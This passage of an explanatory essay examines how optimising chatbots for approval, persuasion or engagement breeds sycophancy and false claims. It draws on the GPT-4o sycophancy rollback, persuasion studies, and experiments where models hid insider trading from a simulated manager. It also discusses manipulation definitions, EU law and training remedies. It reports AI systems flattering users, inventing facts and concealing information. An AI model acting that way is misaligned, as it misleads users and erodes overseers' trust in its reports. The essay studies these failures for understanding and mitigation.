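People don't seem to have found false claims more convincing than true ones. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra false claims gave no further advantage after controlling for the total number. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that a model starts making claims up when it runs out of accurate evidence. Selecting for persuasion can therefore increase falsehood, even if people don't prefer it, when they respond to the amount of evidence and can't tell which parts are invented.

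Instructing Llama to invent facts was meant to test this more directly, and it didn't make Llama more persuasive. But the test was weak, because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. Even if false claims were considerably more convincing than true ones, such a small change would probably not have visibly changed opinions.

Persuasion and accuracy don't always trade off. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) write in the press release *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* that more persuasive models tend to be less accurate. The results for the reward model and the instruction to use facts fit that pattern, but among models given the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Larger models presumably have more true evidence to draw on. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations also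 improved accuracy, though it didn't make them significantly more persuasive.

### Belief change and approval as targets

A man who wants to put his savings into a friend's restaurant would probably approve of a reply that congratulates him. That reply would earn nothing under a reward for belief change, because he already thinks the investment is a good idea. If he had doubts and the friend used a chatbot trained on that reward to recruit investors, the chatbot would be rewarded for removing his doubts, whether or not he enjoyed the conversation. Training for belief change therefore produces arguments against what a person currently thinks, whereas training for approval tends to produce agreement.

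Optimising for user approval and optimising for belief change also differ in who chooses the goal. Users who rate replies are expressing their own wishes, however poorly informed. With belief change, the deployer picks the conclusion, and the user's reaction only measures how well the model is persuading them of it. A public health agency could use this method to correct a dangerous myth, so it isn't harmful in itself, but the reward is the same whether the conclusion is true or false.

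Belief change is also harder to measure than approval. To measure it, Hackenburg and colleagues needed a control group and ratings from before and after each conversation. Most companies and campaigns have only clicks, purchases, donations or votes. El and Zou's simulated voters chose the statement they preferred, so the experiment measured approval and can't show whether opinions changed.

Human approval and success at persuasion may reward much of the same content in practice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI models competed against human persuaders. The models changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 factual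 claims per conversation instead of 37. Its lead over debaters who had trained against the AI disappeared, and people's ratings of its arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100.

In those ratings, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A company that trained a model on how much users said they had learned would therefore reward false claims about as much as true ones.

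Both sets of experiments are limited by their use of paid volunteers. In the 2026 experiments, participants typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, and few voters would choose to debate a chatbot for that long. The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But a campaign needs the effect to last only until polling day, and a fundraiser only until the donor pays. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

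Competition between campaigns could make the loss of accuracy worse. If two opposing campaigns both used such models, their effects on opinion might largely cancel out, but voters would hear false claims from both. A voter who had one conversation with each side would hear about 13 false claims in total if both used the most persuasive configurations from the 2025 experiments.

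## Does the deployer's intention change the outcome?

A deployer's intentions can change the outcome only through its actions, such as choosing which signal to reward, writing the model's instructions and deciding whether to release it. The formula for selection contains only the base model's replies and their scores. It is therefore the same for a campaign that uses a chatbot to persuade voters of a chosen view and for the many deployers that only want their users to get good answers.

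### Aims, instructions, rewards and objectives

Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells an anxious customer, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The claim is false. It comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, and the pharmacy is invented. To explain the reply, we need to separate four things:

| | In the pharmacy example | Where to find evidence of it |
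|---|---|---|
| What the deployer wants | Customers get sound advice | The company's plans and decisions |
| What it tells the model | "Describe the evidence accurately" | The written instructions |
| What the training signal rewards | Agreeing with hopeful customers | Approval rates for hopeful and cautious replies |
| What the trained model aims at | Perhaps nothing beyond a habit of agreeing | Tests that vary what the model gains by misleading people |

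Suppose customers approve of 70% of replies that endorse the supplement and 50% of replies that explain that the evidence is weak. At first, 5% of replies endorse it. If the company keeps retraining the chatbot to imitate approved replies, that share reaches 60% after ten rounds. As in the earlier retraining example, overall approval rises too, so a well-meaning manager would see nothing wrong.

The instruction to be accurate delays the result but doesn't prevent it, because it doesn't change how customers react. If the instruction lowers the starting share of endorsements from 5% to 1%, they take about five more rounds to reach 60%. Instructions to stay truthful also didn't prevent most of the increases in harm that El and Zou measured.

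The trained model's own aim is the hardest of the four to establish, because the same false claim could result from any of the three causes Shi and colleagues suggest. The model may lack information about the evidence, it may have learned that agreement is rewarded, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the customer engaged, that the false belief serves.

Shi and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for the last case. To show it, researchers would need evidence that the model pursues an objective, represents misleading the customer as a way to achieve it, and chooses the reply for that reason. They think most current sycophancy is probably a side effect of training. This affects the remedy, because a better training signal should correct a habit of agreeing but may not remove an objective that the model can pursue in other ways.

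### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The company's stated aim and written principles were both benign. According to the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. Its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

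The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training signal. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with fresher data, changes to memory and other changes. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

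As well as flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. But it generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which the company runs before any user sees a model. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

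Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the test results were positive, and OpenAI released the model because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

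*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decision in more detail. The *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

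The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem informally, but some employees would still have identified it by name before the release.

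The rollback did not remove the sycophancy either. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI meant to reduce sycophancy, but it also wanted to keep these improvements.

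### What the update proves about users' thumbs

OpenAI says each change looked beneficial on its own and that the combination may have tipped the balance. The mathematics of reward tilt shows how this could happen. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, its tilt is the weighted sum of their tilts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \sum_i w_i \Delta_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of signal $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is that signal's tilt towards sycophantic replies.

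Suppose the total tilt starts at −0.5, so that training works against sycophancy, and three planned changes would each raise it by 0.2. With any one of them, the tilt would be −0.3, and a team that tested each change separately would still see light training reduce sycophancy. With all three, the tilt would be +0.1, and training would increase it. (These figures are invented. OpenAI published neither its weights nor its tilts, and a change to memory would also affect which replies the model writes.)

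Because OpenAI shipped the changes together, the case can't show how much of the sycophancy came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem, and called this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. To confirm this, OpenAI would have to compare HH with a version that had every change except the new reward, and it has not published such a comparison.

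The A/B test is better evidence against relying on approval. Whatever made HH sycophantic, users preferred it, and OpenAI used their preference to choose among finished models, much as best-of-N chooses among replies. If OpenAI had removed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training, it might still have released a sycophantic model because users preferred it. But HH differed from the other versions in many ways, so users may have liked its other improvements and tolerated the flattery.

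OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately after the release. They may have had different tastes from the users in the test. Or people may have enjoyed praise in their own conversations but recognised it as flattery in other people's. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In its first account, OpenAI blamed the update on too much attention to short-term feedback, which would fit a gap between what people approve of in the moment and what they think later.

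Some users' approval, however, lasted much longer. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, says that OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored the old model for paying subscribers after strong protests from users. When the company announced GPT-4o's final retirement for 13 February 2026, more than 20,000 people signed petitions, and one man said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

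These users' demand for the model doesn't show that it was good for them, although defenders of the filter view could point out that the users had heard the criticism and still wanted it. OpenAI retired the model partly because it found the harmful outcomes hard to contain, according to people briefed on the decision. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. These cases are weak evidence about the April update, since HH was available for only a few days, and they don't show how many would have had a crisis anyway.

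### A company that sought engagement openly

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Robert Irvine and colleagues openly set out to keep users talking and bring them back. They argue that engagement is the right goal for a chatbot meant to entertain.

The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, that the team had trained on novels because ordinary dialogue made it dull. Best-of-N, with N = 4, then picked the reply most likely to keep the user engaged. In a 30-day test, the team compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

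| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes in the last column are relative and have margins of error of about 4.5 points. If 100 out of 1,000 users had still been active without a reward model, the best version would have kept about 130 active.

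According to the paper's abstract, conversations up to 70% longer led to a rise of more than 30% in retention. In the 30-day test, however, the version that raised retention by 30% made conversations only 17% longer, and the version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Users may have returned because the replies satisfied them rather than because the chatbot kept them talking.

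Irvine and colleagues did not report any measure of false claims, flattery, dependence or wellbeing. They also did not ask users whether they were glad to have spent the time. A user's return would count as a success whether he came back for a good story or because the chatbot had discouraged him from seeing his friends. The experiment shows that selecting replies can increase engagement, but gives no evidence about whether the extra engagement was harmful.

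Later research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives some reason to doubt that people benefit more from a chatbot the more they use it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But heavy use may not have caused this, since people who are already lonely or unhappy may use a chatbot more.

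The contrast between the two companies is also smaller than their stated aims suggest. OpenAI tracked how often people returned to ChatGPT, and its spokesperson said it did so because return visits show that the product is useful. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned employees of severe competition and linked to a memo listing goals that included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

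The deployer's aims matter most when a popular model turns out to be harmful. OpenAI withdrew HH even though users had preferred it, because it cared about more than usage figures. A company that wanted only engagement would have had little reason to withdraw it, apart from bad publicity or legal risk.

### Does manipulation require intent?

OpenAI didn't set out to manipulate anyone, but whether GPT-4o manipulated its users depends partly on the definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish four elements that a definition could include:

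- **Incentive:** influencing people in a certain way raises the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** on one account, people end up worse off than they would have been without the system's action.

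An incentive alone doesn't amount to manipulation, because a model may never learn to act on it. Harm is hard to judge because people also change without AI, and someone has to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. If people know they are being influenced and agree to it, that is persuasion, and if they know but don't agree, it is coercion. Many users noticed GPT-4o's flattery, but they couldn't see the reward that had encouraged it.

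The main argument for including intent in the definition of manipulation is that the definition would otherwise count accidents. A model tries random variations during training, and one of them might be covert, harmful and of a kind that earns a high reward. It seems wrong to call this manipulation if the model did it once by chance. The main argument against requiring intent is that researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Some proposed tests depend on what the model expects its actions to cause, which researchers can't read directly from a language model.

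One compromise is to look for a systematic pattern. The therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues would meet this standard, since it encouraged harmful behaviour in gameable users far more than in others. But a pattern doesn't prove that the chatbot was planning. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of agents as systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. If gameable users had begun to reward restraint, the chatbot might have kept encouraging their harmful behaviour until someone retrained it. In that case, the training process, not the finished model, adapted to what users rewarded.

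Another compromise comes from the philosopher Marcia Baron's account of manipulation between people. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, someone can manipulate without intending to, if they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do it. This standard could apply to a company as well as to a model. A developer that pursues approval after its own testers have warned of flattery is closer to recklessness than one that had no warning, even if neither wants to deceive anyone.

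*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. A shopping assistant secretly instructed to promote one brand clearly fits this definition. GPT-4o fits only if we count its training reward as a hidden objective, although the model may never have represented that reward as a goal.

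Focusing on incentives is probably more useful for preventing harm than focusing on intent, because developers can change incentives. In 2023, before most of the experiments on this question, Carroll and colleagues warned that RLHF probably gives models an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulation. Wen and colleagues later found that a generator could become better at misleading evaluators without being told to. Carroll and colleagues also argue that designers remain responsible for safety, whether or not we attribute intent to their systems.

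### When the selector chooses the false answer

A language model scores every possible next word, and a separate step then selects one, often partly at random. That step can select a false answer even if the model scored the true one higher. In the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026), Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for the mistake of assuming that a false reply is the one the model scored highest.

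To demonstrate this, Shkolnikov gave two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, factual records such as an equipment log with seven warnings. Shkolnikov asked them whether the log contained more than five warnings and measured which answer they favoured before selection. A random selector outside the model then chose between the true and the false answer. It picked the false one about 53% of the time, although the models had favoured the true answer in most cases.

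Any coin toss would give a similar result, so the 53% is unsurprising and only illustrates that a selector can cause an output to be false. The same is true of best-of-N selection by approval, although it isn't random. In the earlier restaurant example, the generator congratulated the investor in only 10% of its replies, but choosing the best of 16 raised this to 81% without changing the generator's probabilities. Chai's chatbot used the same kind of selection.

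The argument is much weaker for RLHF and other forms of training, because they change the generator's probabilities. After enough training, the model itself can come to favour the flattering reply. Shkolnikov would still not call this deceit without evidence that the model favours the reply because it misleads someone.

Shkolnikov tested whether models are sensitive to whether a lie could work, using a simulated trading firm in which a model had traded on inside information and had to report to its manager. Gemma's preference for hiding the information was 33 percentage points stronger when the manager didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. But the effect depended heavily on wording, and fell to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when the questions were framed negatively.

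The experiment also couldn't show where the tendency came from, since the models may have learned it from examples of human deception in their training data. The source matters for claims about a model's goals, but less to the people the model misleads. As Shkolnikov points out, old poker-playing computers cost gamblers money without any intention to deceive.

### How the law treats purpose

Laws differ on whether manipulation has to be intentional. Carroll and colleagues note that American law requires intent for manipulation in financial markets, while British law doesn't. Most American laws on deceptive trade practices don't require intent either, although courts still treat it as important evidence.

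Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's 2021 draft AI Act banned subliminal techniques that an AI system used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour in a way that was likely to harm them or others. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) concluded that this wording required intent. One banned practice was playing an inaudible sound in truck drivers' cabins that pushes them to drive for longer than is safe, with AI used to find the most effective frequency.

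*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that the final version of the Act also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Act bans systems that use such techniques with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company that trains a chatbot to frighten customers into ruinous purchases has such an objective. A company without one could still break the law through its chatbot's effect on people. But unless the techniques are subliminal, they must also be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, so whether the second company breaks the law depends largely on what "purposefully" means.

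*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reads the word strictly, as requiring proof of a manipulative purpose. On this reading, the ban would probably not cover a chatbot that misleads people because its answers are fluent and seem trustworthy. The paper criticises the Act for this, because such a chatbot can do harm without anyone planning it.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman give a broader reading in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before lawmakers had settled the final text. They use the same definition of intent as Carroll and colleagues, which doesn't require a system to reason as a human does. A technique would count as purposeful if the system used it systematically to bring about some outcome, rather than by chance. This could include a technique that a model learned from users' approval, even if nobody at the company wanted it.

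The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, the guidelines set a high bar for harm, requiring significant adverse effects on people's physical or psychological health or financial interests. But they can't settle whether a technique is purposeful if a system learned it without being instructed to use it. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds on its page *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

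The GPT-4o update came less than three months after the ban took effect. On the strict reading, OpenAI could cite its Model Spec and the quick rollback as evidence that it had no manipulative purpose. On the broader reading, a regulator would look at whether the model systematically flattered people and whether this served some objective. On either reading, the regulator would also have to link the flattery to changed decisions and to actual or likely significant harm, which would be difficult for a version that was in use for only a few days.

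## Which changes to the signal reduce the harm?

A company that doesn't want its chatbot to flatter people can change the score, the timing of feedback, the judge, or how strongly it trains the model to maximise the score. Researchers have tested such changes mostly on small models.

### Subtracting points for agreement

The most direct change is to lower the score of replies that agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large this deduction must be to stop training from making sycophancy more common.

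Under the general rule for RLHF, a reply with score $r$ receives the weight $e^{kr}$, where $k$ is the optimisation pressure. Let $m_1$ be the average weight of the base model's sycophantic replies to a message and $m_0$ the average weight of its other replies. If the developer subtracts $\lambda$ from the score of every sycophantic reply, their average weight falls to $e^{-k\lambda} m_1$. The sycophantic share stays where it was if the two averages are equal:

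$$e^{-k\lambda}\, m_1 = m_0$$

Solving for $\lambda$ gives their Theorem 6:

$$\lambda^{*} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The deduction is zero wherever training would not have increased sycophancy anyway.

For a numerical case, suppose 10% of the base model's replies are sycophantic and every other reply scores 1. Of the sycophantic replies, 95% are clumsy and score 0, while 5% are skilful and score 3. (These are the scores from the earlier example of manipulative replies.)

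| Pressure | Sycophantic share without the penalty | Penalty needed | Skilful replies as a share of the sycophantic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 7.4% | 0 | 51% |
| k = 2 | 24% | 0.53 | 96% |
| k = 3 | 69% | 1.00 | 99.8% |

The right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure, k. If a developer calculated a penalty of 0.53 for k = 2 but then trained to k = 3, the sycophantic share would rise to 32%. With the correct penalty for k = 3, the share would stay at 10%, but nearly all of the remaining flattery would be skilful, up from 5% before training. If skilful flattery misleads people more often, harm could grow even though the sycophantic share stayed the same.

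This side effect follows from the penalty's main advantage. Shapira and colleagues prove that the corrected generator is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all generators no more sycophantic than the base model. It therefore keeps everything else that raters taught the model, including their preferences among flattering replies. The penalty also leaves the base model's own sycophancy in place, so a developer who wants less than that needs a larger penalty.

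Calculating a separate penalty for every message would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new messages. The paper therefore also proposes a single penalty for all messages in which the user is wrong. This keeps the average share of sycophantic responses constant, but sycophancy can still rise on messages where raters strongly favour it and fall on others.

### Detecting unwarranted agreement

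To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know whether each reply agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. Agreement can be hard to detect because people often imply their views, and a reply can support those views by what it leaves out.

Errors in the detector matter more as pressure increases. Suppose it misses a fifth of the sycophantic replies in the example above, whatever their score. At k = 3, the sycophantic share would rise to 35%, and the detector would miss more than four-fifths of those replies, because training would have selected for flattery that it doesn't detect.

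Current AI graders probably make errors on this scale. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three of them check the same 28,402 replies from Arena and HH-RLHF for inappropriate agreement. One flagged 42.1%, another 32.2% and the third 30.6%. Any two gave the same verdict on 71–78% of replies. The team's main grader had matched experts on 92.9% of 99 hand-picked cases, so good results on such cases don't guarantee that graders will agree on ordinary conversations.

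Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a similar penalty. They trained a probe on about 400 labelled examples to score each reply for sycophancy, using the reward model's internal activity. Their first set of examples would have taught the probe to penalise all agreement, so they added examples in which the user was sometimes right and sometimes wrong about a film review. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

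They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, scaled so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much across drafts as the original reward did. OpenChat-3.5 then drafted up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and best-of-N selected the draft with the highest reward after the penalty. They measured sycophancy by comparing how often the comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem with how often they did when the user claimed to dislike it.

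As N grew, this gap widened with the original reward model, which was trained on both human and AI preferences, but narrowed with the penalty. This shows that a deduction can reverse the effect of selection, though the test conditions were favourable. The probe's training examples included comments on other poems that users said they liked or disliked, so it had already been trained on the task used in the test. Best-of-32 also applies fairly light selection pressure. Papadatos and Freedman did not train a generator against the probe, which would have given the generator more opportunity to produce flattery that the probe misses. They acknowledge that probes can be brittle, and they left the effect on other qualities for later work.

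The test also didn't use the formula from Theorem 6, which came later. Shapira and colleagues call their remedy theoretical and say the important open question is whether a developer can reduce sycophancy without losing the other benefits of RLHF.

### Feedback after the consequences

A penalty on agreement does little to stop a chatbot from inventing facts the user had no view on. If the user will eventually discover the truth, the developer could wait until then to ask for feedback.

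Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate advice immediately are partly rating their own prediction of how things will turn out. A chatbot can therefore get a better rating by making them expect a better outcome. If people rate the advice after seeing the outcome, false optimism no longer improves the rating.

Waiting for real outcomes can be slow, and letting people suffer bad ones can be unethical. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) therefore uses a language model to simulate them:

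1. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
2. A second model, the world model, simulates what happens next, for example whether the television has the feature that the user needed.
3. An evaluator rates the chatbot with this outcome in view, and training uses that rating.

The simulation can be inaccurate as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. If the world model sometimes gets a television's resolution wrong, the ratings become noisier, but lying about the resolution doesn't raise the chatbot's ratings. If the world model treated the chatbot's claims as facts, the incentive to lie would return. The developer can prevent this by keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

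The main test was a simulated shop. The chatbot could see a table of three products with their prices and eight features each, but the customer could not. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the evaluator and the world model. Liang and colleagues measured the true value of each purchase as follows:

- A customer who bought nothing scored 0.
- A customer whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1.
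- Any other customer scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $1,500 when a suitable television cost $1,000 would score 0.67.

They trained Llama-2-7B with reinforcement learning on each kind of feedback. After training on immediate feedback, satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value averaged −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their needs. In one case, the chatbot claimed two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. After training on hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true value was +0.18. When the much smaller Llama-2-7B also served as the world model, the true value was still +0.12, which supports the claim that the simulation needn't be very accurate.

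The team then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who were given a requirement and chose among products in ten scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
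|---|---|---|
| Rating after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that asked for ratings right after the conversation would have found the two chatbots about equally good. This clearly measures the gap between what people approve of in the moment and what they think once they know more.

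The evidence for hindsight feedback is strong in this setting, but the setting suits it unusually well. Each customer had one requirement, and the outcome revealed whether the product met it. Participants followed assigned requirements and did not spend their own money. No group used the untrained model, so the study shows hindsight feedback is better than immediate feedback, but not how much it improves on the untrained model.

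Liang and colleagues did include the untrained Llama-3-8B in tests on other tasks. One test of sycophancy measured how much answers changed with the user's preferences. The result was 68.5% for the untrained model, 70.0% after training with immediate feedback and 66.7% after training with hindsight feedback. Training in the shop therefore carried over only slightly to sycophancy elsewhere.

Hindsight also has to extend far enough. The paper includes a bound on the error from stopping after $N$ steps. When an evaluator compares two ways of behaving, the difference in value seen so far differs from the true difference by at most

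$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where each step's value lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later step counts for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the error can be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps but is at most 0.05 after 50. A chatbot whose advice pays off for a month and then fails could still receive a high rating from an evaluator who looks only at the first month.

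Many kinds of advice don't have outcomes that show whether the advice was good. To simulate the restaurant investment, the world model would need details of the lease and the debts, which the man may not have mentioned. Someone who follows flattering advice and doesn't apologise to a friend may never find out how the friend would have responded. The rating also wouldn't include the friend's view of the outcome.

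Hindsight feedback also can't correct for changes in what people want, because it still comes from the person the chatbot has influenced, as in the earlier example of Alice's diet. It works best when the user has a fixed goal and was wrong only about the facts.

### AI judges with written principles

A third remedy is to replace the human judge with a language model, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model often judges replies using principles that the developer has written. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers can also combine human and AI feedback, as Anthropic did for Claude 2.

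The argument for AI judges is that they don't share a rater's wish to please the user or a rater's factual mistakes. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to preferences in the human votes, and they think this supports using AI judges. The principles an AI judge follows are also easier to inspect and change than the tastes of thousands of raters.

Papadatos and Freedman found mixed evidence that replacing human votes with AI preferences reduces sycophancy. They also tested Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI preferences. When they used it to choose among OpenChat's drafts, the comments on poems became less sycophantic, even without a penalty for sycophancy. But Starling-LM, a version of OpenChat that other researchers had trained on Starling-RM, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat. Starling-LM's comments became more positive in 70% of cases when the user liked the poem,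 and in 7% when the user disliked it. As with Claude 2, selection and training on the same reward model had different effects. The AI that supplied the preferences was also somewhat sycophantic, so removing human votes hadn't removed the bias entirely.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how written principles can encourage sycophancy. They began with about 3,600 values that an earlier study had identified in real conversations with AI. They used an AI model to look for values that would lead a judge to prefer sycophantic replies, and selected 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a scoring rubric for each value without any instruction about sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

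For each value, the team wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric, using prompts from Arena and HH-RLHF. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several replies to the same prompt and compares their scores. The score that drives training is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

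where $r_i$ is the judge's score for reply $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a slight preference into a strong training signal. Suppose two of eight replies agree with the user, and the judge scores both slightly higher than the other six, which tie. The two agreeing replies receive almost the same reward whether they lead by a tenth of a point or by two points. A slight preference for agreement has less influence if the replies also differ in other ways that affect the judge's scores.

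After 1,000 training steps, the models gave these rates of inappropriate agreement on messages designed to invite it:

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppressed the value | 36.93% |

The gap of 2.95 percentage points between the first and last rows is modest, but all 20 pairs showed a gap in the same direction. Supportiveness had the largest, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and was still growing when training ended, so longer training might have increased it further.

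The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to cause trouble. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Whether an AI judge favours flattery therefore depends on how its rubric is worded. A developer could introduce a preference for flattery by asking for supportive replies without saying what a reply should do when the user is wrong.

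The experiment shows that replacing human votes with an AI judge still leaves a choice about what to reward. That choice now depends on the principles the developer writes and how the model applies them, and either can treat agreement as kindness. The experiment doesn't show whether AI judges are better or worse than people, because the team trained no model on human votes for comparison. It also tested only one small model and one training method.

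An AI judge is more useful when it has evidence that a human rater lacks, as in the repaired version of the reading experiment. But the judge that filtered booking conversations showed that access to the facts isn't always enough.

### Staying close to the base model

A developer can also keep the same score but optimise it less strongly, usually by penalising the model for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises the average score minus $1/k$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, so a smaller $k$ means a stronger penalty.

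If harmful replies have a positive reward tilt, a tighter penalty slows their growth without reversing it. Suppose 10% of replies are sycophantic and each scores half a point more than every other reply. Their share rises to 45% at k = 4. With a tighter penalty, it rises to 23% at k = 2 and 15.5% at k = 1. It stays at 10% only at k = 0, which means no training.

The divergence penalty also restrains improvements. A useful trait with the same starting share and score advantage as sycophancy would lose just as much of its growth. The agreement penalty avoids this by targeting only sycophantic replies, but it needs a detector to identify them, whereas the divergence penalty needs only the two models' probabilities for each reply.

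Tightening the divergence penalty helps much more when harm comes from a few replies with very high scores. In the example with clumsy and skilful flattery, reducing k from 3 to 1 lowers the sycophantic share from 69% to 7.4%, below its starting level. A developer would have to measure the tilt repeatedly during training to find out which pattern applies.

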